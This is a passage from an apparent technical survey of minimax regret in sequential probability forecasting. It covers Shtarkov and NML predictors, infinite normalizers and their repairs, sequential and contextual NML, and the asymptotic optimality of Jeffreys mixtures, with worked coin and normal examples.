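For n tosses, n + 1 distinct coins are always enough, because the likelihood depends on the data only through the number of heads, which has n + 1 possible values. The forecaster finds the weights by solving n + 1 linear equations. Some weights may be negative, as they are for equally spaced coins when n is at least ten. The outcome probabilities are still positive, so the calculation still works, but negative weights cannot be prior probabilities or shares of a gambler's money.

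For some families, no mixture with positive prior weights can match the minimax regret. Barron and colleagues give an example with three experts and a single outcome that has three possible values. The experts' probabilities are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (2/7, 3/7, 2/7). The maximized likelihood is 1/2 for each value, so the Shtarkov predictor gives each 1/3 and has regret ln 1.5 = 0.41 nats. Every expert gives the middle value at least 3/7, so no average of them with positive weights can lower it to 1/3. The best mixture uses the third expert alone and has a largest regret of ln 1.75 = 0.56 nats.

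### When the normalizer is infinite

S is always finite when there are finitely many possible sequences, but it is often infinite when outcomes are unbounded. If S is infinite, no predictor can have bounded regret, because if some q had regret of at most c on every sequence, p̂(yⁿ) would be at most eᶜq(yⁿ) everywhere, and S would be at most eᶜ.

The family of exponential distributions is a simple example where S is infinite. Each expert gives a positive outcome y the density θe^(−θy), and the best expert for n outcomes with average ȳ has θ = 1/ȳ. The maximized likelihood is therefore ȳ⁻ⁿe⁻ⁿ. For one outcome this is 1/(ey), and the area under that curve is infinite both near zero and towards infinity. With more outcomes, S is still infinite because every tenfold range of ȳ adds the same amount to it.

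Normal experts with known standard deviation σ and an unrestricted mean μ have the same problem. The best expert has mean ȳ, so the maximized likelihood depends only on how far the outcomes lie from ȳ. Adding the same constant to every outcome doesn't change this likelihood, so its integral over all possible outcomes is infinite.

Clarke and Chanda nevertheless report a finite normalizer for this case, 1/√(2πσ²). They rotate the coordinates so that one of them is √n·ȳ and the other n − 1 describe the deviations from the average. The maximized likelihood does not depend on √n·ȳ, so its integral over that coordinate is infinite, but their calculation integrates only over the other coordinates. Their constant is therefore the contribution to S from each unit of √n·ȳ.

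The constant also fails a more general check. Since p̂ is at least as large as any single expert's density, S can never be below 1. With σ = 1, the reported constant is 0.40, which would mean a regret of −0.92 nats on every sequence. A forecaster would then always beat the best expert in hindsight, even when the data came from one of the experts. The error does not affect the survey's point forecast, ȳ, which is just the next outcome with the highest maximized likelihood. But without some restriction, the normalized density and its regret guarantee do not exist.

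*Regret and Jeffreys Integrals in Exp. Families* (Grünwald and Harremoës, 2009) gives a test for one-dimensional exponential families whose parameter range is cut off at one end. The normalizer is finite exactly when the KL divergence between some fixed expert and the experts approaching the open end stays bounded in at least one direction. As a coin's probability of heads approaches 1, its divergence from the fair coin approaches ln 2, so the coin family's normalizer is finite. For exponential experts, the divergence grows without bound in both directions as the mean grows, so the normalizer is infinite.

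### Restricting the range or waiting for data

*Entropic Strict Minimum Message Length and Its Connections to PAC-Bayes and NML* (2026) lists restricted, conditional and weighted versions of NML as the usual replacements when S is infinite.

The restricted version limits the parameter. If the normal experts' means must lie between −A and A, the normalizer becomes

S = 1 + 2A√n / (σ√(2π)).

The second term comes from data whose average lies inside the range. The 1 comes from data whose average lies outside, where the best remaining expert is at the nearer boundary. With σ = 1, A = 10 and n = 100, the minimax regret is ln 80.8 = 4.39 nats. Widening the range tenfold raises it by about 2.3 nats. The regret is small even for a wide range, but it is measured only against experts inside that range. If the data average 50 and A is 10, the forecaster can lose far more than the best unrestricted expert.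 Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, find the restriction unsatisfactory because there is no rule for choosing the boundaries.

Restricting the data instead is riskier. Miyaguchi (2017), in *Normalized Maximum Likelihood with Luckiness for Multivariate Normal Distributions*, objects that no limit set in advance is guaranteed to include all future outcomes. The restricted predictor assigns zero density to outcomes beyond the limit, so a single one would produce an infinite loss.

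Conditional NML starts forecasting only after a few initial outcomes. It holds those outcomes fixed and normalizes p̂ only over what may follow. For the normal and exponential families, one initial outcome is enough to make the normalizer finite. After t outcomes, the conditional predictor for normal experts forecasts the next one with a normal density centered on ȳ, with variance σ²(1 + 1/t). The extra σ²/t reflects the remaining uncertainty about the best mean and shrinks as data arrive. This approach needs no boundaries, but it offers no forecast, and therefore no guarantee, for the initial outcomes, which matters mainly when the record is short.

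### The Bayes Shtarkov predictor

The weighted version gives each expert a weight w(θ) and multiplies its likelihood by that weight before maximizing. The result is the *Bayes Shtarkov predictor*,

q_w(yⁿ) = max over θ of w(θ)p(yⁿ | θ) / S_w,

where S_w is the sum or integral of the numerator over all sequences. Equal weights give the ordinary Shtarkov predictor. In general the weights do not need to add up to 1, and S_w only has to be finite. Grünwald and Roos call w a "luckiness function", because the forecaster is lucky if the data favor an expert with a high weight. What such weights can mean when no expert is true is a separate question.

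Shtarkov's proof carries over with w(θ)p(yⁿ | θ) in place of p(yⁿ | θ). As Miyaguchi states, q_w is the unique predictor that minimizes the largest value of ln(w(θ)p(yⁿ | θ)/q(yⁿ)) over experts and sequences. The regret against expert θ is therefore at most

ln S_w + ln(1/w(θ)).

The second term is the same penalty as in the mixture's bound. For a countable family whose weights add up to 1, S_w is at most 1, because the largest weighted likelihood is at most their sum. The first term is then zero or negative, so the Bayes Shtarkov predictor's bound is at least as good as the mixture's against every expert. With the two coin experts, equal weights and four tosses, S_w is 0.713, and the bound is 0.35 nats, compared with 0.69 for the mixture.

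The improvement comes from probability that a two-part code leaves unused. That code gives each sequence the implied probability max w_k p_k(yⁿ), and these probabilities usually sum to less than 1. The Bayes Shtarkov predictor scales them up so that they sum to exactly 1. The mixture instead adds the contributions of the other experts, and it can still do better on particular data. On head, head, tail, head, the mixture's regret is 0.23 nats, compared with 0.35 for the Bayes Shtarkov predictor.

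In a continuous family, a mixture's weight density w describes how weight is spread over ranges of experts, so relabeling the experts requires rescaling the density. The Bayes Shtarkov predictor uses the height of w at a single expert, so rescaling would change its predictions. Suppose a forecaster spreads weight evenly over coins labeled by their probability of heads, θ. Relabeling the coins by their log odds of heads turns the even density into θ(1 − θ). The mixture gives two heads in two flips probability 1/3 under either labeling, but the Bayes Shtarkov predictor's probability changes from 0.40 to 0.31. Its weights should therefore be numbers assigned to each expert that stay the same when the experts are relabeled.

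Weights solve the problem of the normal mean. Let w be a normal density with center μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. As a function of μ, the weighted likelihood is then a bell curve whose width depends on n but not on the data. Its integral, which defines the mixture, is its peak times a constant. After normalization the constant disappears, so the Bayes Shtarkov predictor and the mixture with the same weights are identical. Its regret against the expert with mean μ is at most

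½ ln(1 + nσ₀²/σ²) + (μ − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²).

With σ = σ₀ = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 2.31 nats for the expert at μ₀ and 6.81 nats for an expert three units away. It grows without limit as μ moves away from μ₀. This is unavoidable, because no predictor can have bounded regret against every mean.

Miyaguchi derives a closed form for the predictor when the experts are multivariate normal with unknown means and covariances. With suitable weights, the one-step forecasts are Student t densities, which resemble normal densities but have heavier tails. These forecasts do not depend on the horizon, so the predictor defines a single stochastic process. Grünwald and Roos note that weighted NML and a Bayesian mixture agree exactly only in special cases.

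The other two repairs are also choices of weights. Setting w(θ) to one inside a chosen range and zero outside it restricts the parameter to that range. Setting w(θ) to the likelihood of the first few outcomes gives the conditional version. Grünwald and Roos favor the conditional version as a default when equal weights fail, because the data determine the weights.

### Treating each round as the last

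A forecaster who does not know the horizon can use *sequential NML*, which treats the next outcome in every round as if it were the last. For each possible next outcome, the forecaster computes the maximized likelihood of the data so far followed by that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

For coins, it forecasts heads with probability 0.5 at first and 0.8 after one head, whatever the horizon. After two heads, the maximum likelihood is 1 if the third toss is a head and 4/27 if it is a tail, so the forecast for heads is 27/31 = 0.871. After a head and a tail, the two likelihoods are equal and the forecast is 0.5. Multiplying the forecasts gives probability 0.0516 to head, head, tail and 0.0500 to head, tail, head, so order matters even though every expert assigns these two sequences the same probability. The largest regret over three tosses is 1.086 nats, slightly above the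 minimax value of ln(26/9) = 1.061.

Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2011 result by Kotłowski and Grünwald that in general exponential families the regret of this short-sighted method exceeds the optimum by no more than a constant. Earlier work by Hedayati and Bartlett had shown that looking one step ahead is exactly optimal only if sequential NML ignores the order of the outcomes, and that sequential NML then equals both conditional NML and the Jeffreys mixture. Bartlett and colleagues find that only three kinds of one-dimensional exponential family qualify: the normal family with known variance, the gamma family with fixed shape, and the Tweedie family of order 3/2, in which each outcome is the sum of a Poisson-distributed number of exponentially distributed amounts. Smooth one-to-one transformations of the outcomes preserve the property, so the Pareto family also qualifies, but the coin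 and Poisson families do not.

The reason lies in the regret of the Jeffreys mixture. In an exponential family, an expert's likelihood relative to the best expert θ̂ is exp(−nD(P_θ̂‖P_θ)). The mixture's regret is the same on every sequence only if the integral

∫ exp(−nD(P_θ̂‖P_θ)) √I(θ) dθ

takes the same value for every θ̂, where I(θ) is the Fisher information. For the normal mean, √I(θ) is constant and the divergence depends only on the distance between θ̂ and θ, so shifting θ̂ changes nothing. For the gamma family, the divergence depends only on the ratio of the two means, and the Jeffreys weights treat every tenfold range of means alike. The coin family has no such symmetry. Its range has ends, and a best expert at an end has neighbors on only one side.

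In all three qualifying families the ordinary normalizer is infinite, so the optimality is conditional on one or more initial outcomes. The exponential family, a special case of the gamma, shows the result. After n outcomes with total s, the sequential NML density for the next outcome is

n sⁿ / (s + y)ⁿ⁺¹.

The Jeffreys mixture gives the same density. Clarke and Chanda use the peak of such densities as a point forecast. Here the peak is always at zero, and they describe that forecast as not useful. The problem is the choice of the peak. If ten outcomes average 5, the density's median is 3.6, which is a reasonable forecast.

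### Adding side information

Most forecasters see some side information, or *context*, before each outcome, such as today's air pressure before tomorrow's rain. If the forecaster knows all the contexts in advance, the theory hardly changes. Each expert becomes an ordinary distribution over outcome sequences, and the minimax regret is the logarithm of the corresponding Shtarkov sum. The problem is harder when nature reveals each context just before the round and may choose it in response to earlier outcomes.

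Liu, Attias and Roy, in *Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts*, solved this case in 2024 for outcomes with finitely many possible values. They represent nature's plan as a *context tree* x, which specifies the next context for every possible history of outcomes. Following a sequence y through the tree gives its contexts x(y). For each tree, the contextual Shtarkov sum is

S(x) = Σ over y of max over experts f of P_f(y | x(y)),

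and the minimax regret is the logarithm of the largest such sum over all trees. The result holds for any class of experts, including experts whose forecasts depend on earlier outcomes and contexts.

A small example shows why trees matter. Suppose there are two rounds, three possible contexts a, b and c, and four experts who are always certain.

| Expert | Forecast in a | Forecast in b | Forecast in c |
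|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | heads | heads |
| 2 | heads | tails | heads |
| 3 | tails | heads | heads |
| 4 | tails | heads | tails |

If nature must fix both contexts in advance, the experts predict at most three different sequences, and the minimax regret is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. But nature can start with a and then show b after heads and c after tails. Each of the four possible sequences now has an expert who predicted it perfectly, and the minimax regret rises to ln 4 = 1.39 nats.

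The optimal predictor is *contextual NML*. For each possible next outcome, it adds that outcome to the record and finds the largest contextual Shtarkov sum that nature could still produce. It then assigns the outcomes probabilities proportional to these sums. Without contexts, it reduces to the ordinary Shtarkov predictor.

Earlier work bounded the regret using the number of experts needed to approximate the whole class to a given accuracy. Liu and colleagues improve the best of those bounds with a short proof. They also point to two classes for which these numbers are of the same order at every accuracy, yet the minimax regret grows roughly like √n in one and n^(2/3) in the other, so the number of experts does not determine the regret by itself. The contextual Shtarkov sum gives the regret exactly, but computing it requires a search over every possible continuation of the data. Liu and colleagues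 leave efficient algorithms with provable guarantees to future work.

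## What it means that mixtures are asymptotically optimal

Over two coin tosses, the Jeffreys mixture's largest regret is 0.98 nats, and the Shtarkov predictor's is 0.92. Statisticians often call mixtures asymptotically optimal, which suggests that such differences disappear as the horizon grows. Whether they do depends on the prior weights and on which of several claims the phrase is used to make.

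### Three claims with the same name

Rₙ denotes a predictor's largest regret over all sequences of length n, and ln Sₙ denotes the smallest Rₙ that any predictor can achieve.

*Universality* means that the regret per outcome, Rₙ/n, tends to zero. Sancetta defines it for expected regret, with the source in the family, and calls the definition "quite forgiving". Universality holds for almost any reasonable prior weights. In one of Sancetta's examples, each outcome is θ times the previous one plus noise, and the mixture is universal even if θ = 1, where the series never settles. Universality also holds for other loss functions, such as squared error, if the losses have bounded moments of an order above one. But Clarke (2012), in *Comment on Article by Sancetta*, finds the concept weak. A predictor with a regret of n^0.9 is universal, yet its regret after 10,000 outcomes is almost 4,000 nats,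 whereas a good mixture of coins has a regret of about five.

A predictor has *the best growth rate* if Rₙ/ln n tends to d/2, the smallest possible limit in a smooth family with d parameters. Its regret can still exceed the minimax value by a constant, or even by an amount that grows more slowly than ln n.

*Asymptotic minimaxity* means that Rₙ − ln Sₙ tends to zero. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998) make a claim this strong in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, where they say that mixture codes achieve the optimum "to within asymptotically vanishing terms".

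Only asymptotic minimaxity guarantees that a mixture m is close to the Shtarkov predictor q*. If Rₙ is at most ln Sₙ + ε, then m(yⁿ) is at least e^(−ε) q*(yⁿ) for every sequence. Since both distributions sum to 1, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most ε.

The coin family separates the claims. The table gives the largest regret in nats.

| Predictor | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses | Growth for large n |
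|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform mixture | 4.62 | 9.21 | ln n |
| Jeffreys mixture | 2.88 | 5.18 | ½ ln n + 0.57 |
| Shtarkov | 2.58 | 4.84 | ½ ln n + 0.23 |

Both mixtures are universal, but only the Jeffreys mixture has the best growth rate in the worst case, and neither is asymptotically minimax. The uniform mixture also has the best growth rate on each sequence whose fraction of heads converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but its excess over ½ ln n grows without bound as that value approaches 0 or 1. A result can therefore hold for each such sequence separately but fail for the worst sequence.

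Prior weights matter for asymptotic minimaxity even with two experts. With equal weights on the coins at 0.5 and 0.75, the mixture's largest regret exceeds the minimax value by 0.28 nats over four tosses. By 100 tosses, the two coins rarely give similar probabilities to the same sequence, so S is about 1.99, and the largest regret and the minimax value are both 0.69 nats. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the mixture's largest regret tends to ln 10 = 2.30 nats, and its gap from the minimax value tends to 1.61 nats.

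### How Jeffreys weights equalize regret

For a continuous family, the Laplace approximation puts the mixture's regret at

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln( √|Î| / w(θ̂) ).

Only the second term depends on the data. In an exponential family, the observed information Î equals the Fisher information I(θ̂) on every sequence, so a weight density proportional to √|I(θ)| makes the ratio constant. Dividing by the total, C = ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ, turns it into the Jeffreys prior, and the regret becomes

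(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln C

for every θ̂ away from the edges of the parameter range. Raising the weight density in one place means lowering it in another, where the regret would then rise.

This value is also the best possible, up to a vanishing amount. Suppose the Jeffreys mixture itself generates the sequences. No predictor then has lower average regret than the mixture, because the data follow the mixture's distribution. The mixture's regret is close to the constant above on nearly all the sequences it generates, so its average regret is close to that constant too. A predictor's largest regret is at least its average, so no predictor's largest regret can be noticeably below the constant. Takeuchi and Barron prove this lower bound for general smooth families, including non-exponential ones, whenever C is finite.

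For a coin, √I(θ) is 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which integrates to π. At 100 tosses, the formula gives

½ ln(100/2π) + ln π = 2.53 nats.

The exact minimax regret is 2.58 nats, and the difference of 0.05 shrinks like 1/√n. For normal experts with standard deviation 1 and means between −10 and 10, the formula gives 4.38 nats at n = 100, and the exact value is 4.39.

The square root of the Fisher information measures how quickly the experts' forecasts change with θ. The divergence between coins with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.02 is 0.0031 nats per toss, about 16 times the divergence between coins with θ = 0.50 and θ = 0.51. A range of θ near zero therefore contains more distinguishable coins than one of the same width near 0.5, and the Jeffreys prior gives it more weight. Multiplying C by (n/2π)^(d/2) gives the approximate number of distinguishable experts at horizon n. For 100 tosses this is 12.5, close to the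 exact Shtarkov sum of 13.2.

If one of the experts generates the data, the corresponding minimax value for expected regret is lower by half a nat per parameter, according to a result by Clarke and Barron that Takeuchi and Barron cite. Regret is then measured against that expert, which on average loses about d/2 nats more than the expert chosen in hindsight.

### Correcting the edges

The Jeffreys mixture does not equalize regret when the coin's probability of heads is near 0 or 1. At 100 tosses, its regret compares with the exact minimax value of 2.581 nats as follows.

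| Heads in 100 tosses | Jeffreys regret | Difference from minimax |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.531 | −0.050 |
| 10 | 2.534 | −0.047 |
| 1 | 2.569 | −0.012 |
| 0 | 2.876 | +0.295 |

The mixture's regret exceeds the minimax value on only two of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, all heads and all tails. The mixture assigns n tails a probability of about 1/√(πn), and the Shtarkov predictor assigns about √2 times as much, so the excess approaches ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 nats, not zero, as n grows. At long horizons, the mixture's regret also exceeds the minimax value on sequences with exactly one head, by about 0.04 nats.

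The two predictors are still close on average. If the Shtarkov predictor generates the 100 tosses, the Jeffreys mixture's expected loss is only 0.007 nats higher than the Shtarkov predictor's. A forecaster who cares about average performance can ignore the gap, but it matters if the forecaster wants a guarantee for every sequence.

Xie and Barron (2000), in *Asymptotic minimax regret for data compression, gambling, and prediction*, aimed for the best constant as well as the best growth rate. Their correction for coins splits a small share ε of the prior weight equally between two extra coins, one with heads probability 1/n and the other with 1 − 1/n. The coin at 1/n gives n tails a probability of about 1/e, so the mixture's probability for that sequence is at least about ε/(2e). With ε = n^(−1/8), this bound shrinks much more slowly than 1/√n, which removes the excess regret. For the remaining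 sequences, the correction adds at most −ln(1 − ε) to the regret, which tends to zero.

The formula can perform badly at practical horizons. At n = 100, it moves 56% of the weight to the two extra coins and raises the largest regret to 3.36 nats, compared with 2.88 for the uncorrected mixture. With the formula's ε, the correction starts to reduce the largest regret only at about 20,000 tosses. *Achievability of Asymptotic Minimax Regret in Online and Batch Prediction* (Watanabe, Roos and Myllymäki, 2013) compared this choice of ε with one tuned numerically for each horizon and found that the tuned version did much better. At 100 tosses, giving the extra coins about 11% of the weight lowers the largest regret to 2.65 nats.

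They also propose a simpler correction. They replace the ½ in the Jeffreys forecast with a smaller number α, so that the forecast for heads after k heads in t tosses is (k + α)/(t + 2α), where

α = ½ − ln 2/(2 ln n).

The formula for α comes from setting the regret on n identical outcomes equal to the regret on a balanced sequence. For 100 tosses, α is 0.425 and the largest regret is 2.64 nats. For a million tosses, α is 0.475, so it approaches 1/2 very slowly. Watanabe and colleagues prove that this mixture is asymptotically minimax on all sequences, and that an analogous mixture is also asymptotically minimax for outcomes with any fixed number of categories.

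Takeuchi and Barron handle a different kind of edge, which appears when the forecaster restricts the family to a smaller range of parameters. Suppose the family includes only coins whose probability of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, and 20% of the tosses are heads. Half of the likelihood's bell curve then lies outside the range, so a mixture with ordinary Jeffreys weights has about ln 2 more regret than it does on sequences in the middle of the range. Their correction divides the weight density by roughly the fraction of the bell curve that lies inside the range, which doubles the density at the edge. The region that needs extra weight narrows as n grows, so the added regret on other sequences goes to zero.

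### Can one set of weights serve every horizon?

Both successful corrections for the full coin family depend on n. Mixtures need this dependence because no fixed weights w(θ) make them asymptotically minimax. Such weights would have to keep the regret to at most ½ ln(n/2π) + ln π, up to a vanishing term, at every θ̂ between 0 and 1. By the Laplace approximation, w(θ) would then be at least as large as the Jeffreys density everywhere, and since both integrate to 1, they would be equal. But the Jeffreys mixture's regret is too high on all heads and all tails. Concentrating some of the weight on particular coins does not help, because it leaves less for the rest.

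Watanabe and colleagues conjecture that, for a large class of models, no predictor of any kind can be asymptotically minimax without knowing the horizon. They prove a version with an extra condition, which for coins is that the predictor's regret never falls below the minimax value by more than some fixed margin smaller than ½ ln 2. The proof compares a long horizon n with a much shorter one, such as √n. The short-horizon Shtarkov predictor gives an opening run of heads about √2 times the probability that the long-horizon predictor does. A predictor that stays close enough to the long-horizon solution must therefore give the run too little probability at the short horizon.

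The conjecture remains plausible without that condition. By de Finetti's theorem, any horizon-free coin predictor that ignores the order of the outcomes is a mixture with fixed weights, and the argument above rules those out. A counterexample would therefore have to depend on the order. Sequential NML does, and Watanabe and colleagues tested a generalization of it that normalizes the maximized likelihood over blocks of k rounds instead of one. On alternating heads and tails, larger blocks brought the regret closer to the minimax value, but even with k = 1,000 the gap kept growing with n.

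### Families that are not exponential

Outside exponential families, the Jeffreys mixture can fail even when θ̂ is far from any edge. Its regret is approximately

(d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln C + ½ ln( |Î| / |I(θ̂)| ),

and the last term need not vanish. For identical outcomes in the Cauchy family, it is ln 2 = 0.69 nats at every horizon.

Changing the weights on the same experts doesn't solve the problem, because two sequences can have the same best expert but different observed information, and the weight density at that expert has to be the same for both. To compensate for the worst Cauchy sequences, the density would have to be twice the Jeffreys density at every center. The total weight would then be 2, but a mixture's weights must total 1.

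Takeuchi and Barron solve it by giving a little weight to densities outside the family. For a family with one parameter, let V(y | θ) be the observed information from a single outcome y divided by the Fisher information, minus 1. They form the *tilted* densities

p(y | θ) exp( βV(y | θ) − ψ(θ, β) ),

where ψ makes the total probability 1. With β = 0 this is the original expert. A positive β favors outcomes that raise the observed information. For the Cauchy family, these are outcomes near the center, so the density has a sharper peak.

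With β = 0.1, the tilted Cauchy density gives an outcome exactly at its center about 0.29 nats less loss than the original expert does, which adds up to 28.7 nats over 100 identical outcomes. The small prior weight on the tilted densities adds several nats to the mixture's loss, but its total is still well below that of every original expert. Its regret on this sequence is negative because the benchmark includes only the original family.

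The proof splits the sequences by how far the observed information is from the Fisher information. If the relative difference δ shrinks to zero, the excess term vanishes without help from the tilted densities. If δ is somewhat larger than 1/√n, the tilted densities provide a gain of order nδ², which exceeds the logarithmic penalty for their small weight. These ranges overlap, so every sequence falls into at least one group. The tilted densities need a weight of only n^(−r) for some positive r, so the extra regret on ordinary sequences tends to zero.

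Some families are part of a natural larger family. For example, normal distributions whose standard deviation equals their mean form a one-parameter curve inside the two-parameter normal family. When the average and spread of the data do not match, some normal distribution off the curve fits better than any on it. Takeuchi and Barron show that it is then enough to put a small weight on a suitable bounded part of the larger family. For families whose experts are weighted averages of fixed densities, they state a result that also covers sequences at the edges, but their manuscript still contains an unresolved query about one step of the matching lower bound.

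The experts do not have to treat outcomes as independent. Takeuchi and Barron cite an earlier proof that Jeffreys mixtures reach the minimax value for fixed-order Markov chains, where each forecast depends on a fixed number of recent outcomes. These families are not exactly exponential, but the difference between the two kinds of information goes to zero as n grows.

### Exact weights at a finite horizon

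The Shtarkov predictor exactly equals a mixture with possibly negative weights in settings beyond coins, too. Barron and colleagues (2014) prove this for any family whose likelihoods depend on the data only through a summary with finitely many values, such as the number of heads. Suppose the summary has M possible values. Each expert's probabilities for them form a vector of M numbers. If M of these vectors are linearly independent, every vector of length M is a weighted sum of them, including the one that describes the maximized likelihood.

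In their three-expert example, no positive weights reach the minimax regret. The only weights that do are −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3, which give each outcome probability 1/3. The negative weights remove the middle outcome's surplus probability.

In exponential families, the exact weights Wₙ, before normalization, satisfy

∫ exp(−nD(P_θ̂‖P_θ)) Wₙ(dθ) = 1

for every possible θ̂. The total of these weights is the Shtarkov sum. Jeffreys weights multiplied by (n/2π)^(d/2) C are an approximate solution. For 100 coin tosses, they make the integral 0.997 when half the tosses are heads, but only 0.71 when none are.

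The exact solutions correct this shortfall. Barron and colleagues place n + 1 coins at evenly spaced quantiles of the Jeffreys prior, so equal weights would approximate that prior. The weights that reproduce the Shtarkov predictor are nearly equal except at the two ends, where they are larger. Xie and Barron's asymptotic correction also adds weight near the ends.

Evenly spaced heads probabilities work less well because the exact weights become very large as n grows, with positive and negative terms that nearly cancel, so small rounding errors can spoil the forecasts. Takeuchi and Barron enlarge the original family, and Barron and colleagues suggest using negative weights within it as an alternative. Both methods produce distributions that positive weights on the original experts cannot.

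### Low regret and good forecasts

A mixture can be asymptotically minimax and still have high loss. If 100 tosses alternate between heads and tails, the best model with a fixed bias loses 69.3 nats, because it cannot represent the pattern, and the Jeffreys mixture loses 71.8. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and then gives probability 0.99 to the opposite of the previous toss loses only 1.7.

Asymptotic optimality also does not imply that the forecasts approach a true distribution. On the alternating sequence, the mixture's forecasts approach 0.5, although the next toss is easy to predict. Clarke and Chanda rule out arguments from convergence in M-open problems because there is no true model to converge to. Their objection does not apply to the limits of worst-case regret. These limits are taken over games of increasing length, and for each length n, Rₙ and Sₙ depend only on the family and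 the predictor, not on any source of data.

A small total regret is also weak evidence of how good any single forecast is. After 100 tails, the Jeffreys mixture gives heads a probability of 0.005. If the next toss is a head, the mixture loses 5.3 nats in one round, yet its regret falls from 2.88 to 2.57 because the loss of the best coin in hindsight rises by more.

A forecaster can achieve the best growth rate of regret and still make infinitely many careless forecasts. Suppose a forecaster follows the Jeffreys mixture except in rounds 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before. In those rounds the forecaster ignores the data and gives heads probability 0.5. Each of these forecasts adds at most ln 2 to the total loss, and their number grows so slowly that the regret divided by ln n still tends to ½.

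In his comment on Sancetta, Clarke conjectures that if an expert in the family is true, the forecast after t outcomes has an expected extra loss of about d/(2t). He reasons that the mixture soon forecasts almost like its best-fitting expert θ̂. The divergence between the true expert θ and θ̂ is approximately ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ I(θ)(θ − θ̂), and the quadratic form averages d/t. Clarke derives the result for a normal mean and only sketches the general case.

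With equal weights on all normal means, the calculation is exact. The mixture gives the same forecasts as conditional NML, and its expected extra loss after t outcomes is

½ ln(1 + 1/t),

which is close to 1/(2t). Adding this from t = 1 to n − 1 gives ½ ln n, so the costs of individual rounds account for the familiar growth rate. Half of the total over 10,000 rounds comes from the first 100.

Clarke mistakenly adds that, in the normal case, the result holds without averaging over past data. If the average of 100 outcomes is two standard errors from the true mean, the next forecast has an expected extra loss of 0.020 nats, four times the typical 0.005. If the average equals the true mean, the extra loss is almost zero.

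The best weights also depend on whether the forecaster wants to minimize total regret or regret in the next round. Watanabe and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Krichevsky that, for forecasts of the form (k + α)/(t + 2α), an α of about 0.509 minimizes the worst expected extra loss in the next round. This is slightly above the Jeffreys value of ½. Their own correction for total regret moves α below ½.

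Clarke argues that the loss in each round should be considered separately because a forecaster can change methods between rounds. A large expected loss in the current round would be a reason to switch predictors, even if the average over all rounds still tended to zero. The d/(2t) rule can guide that choice only if an expert in the family is true. Otherwise, a shortcoming shared by every expert may add to the next forecast's loss, and that part of the loss need not shrink as t grows.

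## Random data from a source outside the family

The d/(2t) rule for the extra loss in a mixture's next forecast assumes that an expert in the family generated the data. If the outcomes are instead independent draws from a single distribution P outside the family, expected regret is measured against the closest expert, the one with the smallest KL divergence from P. A shortcoming that all the experts share raises the closest expert's loss as well as the mixture's, so it need not raise expected regret.

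### Three minimax values

Feder and Polyanskiy compare what a forecaster can guarantee under three assumptions about the data. C_n is the smallest achievable value of the largest expected regret when an expert in the family generates the data. F_n is the corresponding value when the source may be any distribution at all, as long as the outcomes are independent draws from it. Γ_n is the minimax regret over all sequences, the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum. They satisfy

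C_n ≤ F_n ≤ Γ_n.

Each assumption allows more sources than the one before, so the values can only rise.

In smooth families, Γ_n typically exceeds C_n by about half a nat per parameter, which leaves room for F_n to lie anywhere in between. Feder and Polyanskiy locate it for d-dimensional normal experts with variance 1 in every direction, whose means fill a closed, bounded region. They prove that

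F_n = C_n + o(1) and Γ_n = C_n + d/2 + o(1),

where o(1) stands for an amount that vanishes as n grows. For one-dimensional experts with means between −10 and 10 and a horizon of 100, C_n is about 3.88 nats and Γ_n about 4.38. A forecaster who knows only that the outcomes are independent draws from some fixed distribution can therefore get almost the same guarantee as one who knows that an expert is true.

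The extra d/2 in Γ_n comes from competing with the best expert in hindsight instead of the expert closest to the source. Feder and Polyanskiy illustrate this with sources for which every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely, though the outcomes need not be independent. One such source is a random shuffle of a fixed list of numbers. The closest expert is then the best expert for that list, and the minimax value is again Γ_n.

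### When the experts have the wrong variance

Neither the Jeffreys mixture nor the Shtarkov predictor attains F_n in the normal family. A one-dimensional calculation shows why. Let the experts have variance 1 and means between −b and b. Their Fisher information is constant, so the Jeffreys prior is uniform. Let the source have mean μ inside this range, variance v and light tails.

When the average outcome ȳ is well inside the range, the mixture's regret is

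½ ln(n/2π) + ln 2b,

which equals Γ_n up to a vanishing amount. This compares the mixture with the best expert in hindsight, whose mean is ȳ. The closest expert has mean μ, and its loss is higher by

(n/2)(ȳ − μ)².

Since ȳ has variance v/n, this difference averages v/2. Against the closest expert, the mixture's expected regret is therefore

Γ_n − v/2 + o(1) = C_n + (1 − v)/2 + o(1).

At v = 1, the source has the variance the experts assume, and the formula gives C_n. For a normal source with mean 0, a range from −10 to 10 and 100 outcomes, the formula gives the following values in nats. The last column shows how much more the closest expert loses, on average, than a forecaster who knows the source.

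| Source variance | Mixture's expected regret | Closest expert's extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.25 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.38 | 80.7 |
| 9 | −0.12 | 290.1 |

If v is below 1, the average stays close to μ, so the closest expert does almost as well as the best expert in hindsight. The mixture's expected regret then exceeds C_n and approaches Γ_n as v goes to zero. If v is above 1, the average strays further from μ. The mixture follows the average but the closest expert is fixed, so the mixture's expected regret falls and eventually becomes negative. The forecasts are still poor at v = 9, because the mixture does only slightly better than an expert that itself loses 290 nats more than necessary.

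The same reasoning applies to other one-parameter exponential families if v is the source's variance divided by the closest expert's. For families built on a transformation of the outcomes, these are the variances of the transformed values. In *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, Grünwald and de Rooij (2005) prove that the average advantage of hindsight tends to v/2 when outcomes have finitely many possible values, and they conjecture that this holds more generally.

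Other weights on the same normal experts do not help. Feder and Polyanskiy leave open whether any Bayes mixture can attain F_n, but sources with zero variance rule it out for mixtures of these experts. Such a source repeats a single number c, so the closest expert is also the best in hindsight. The mixture's regret is minus the logarithm of

∫ exp(−n(c − μ)²/2) w(μ) dμ.

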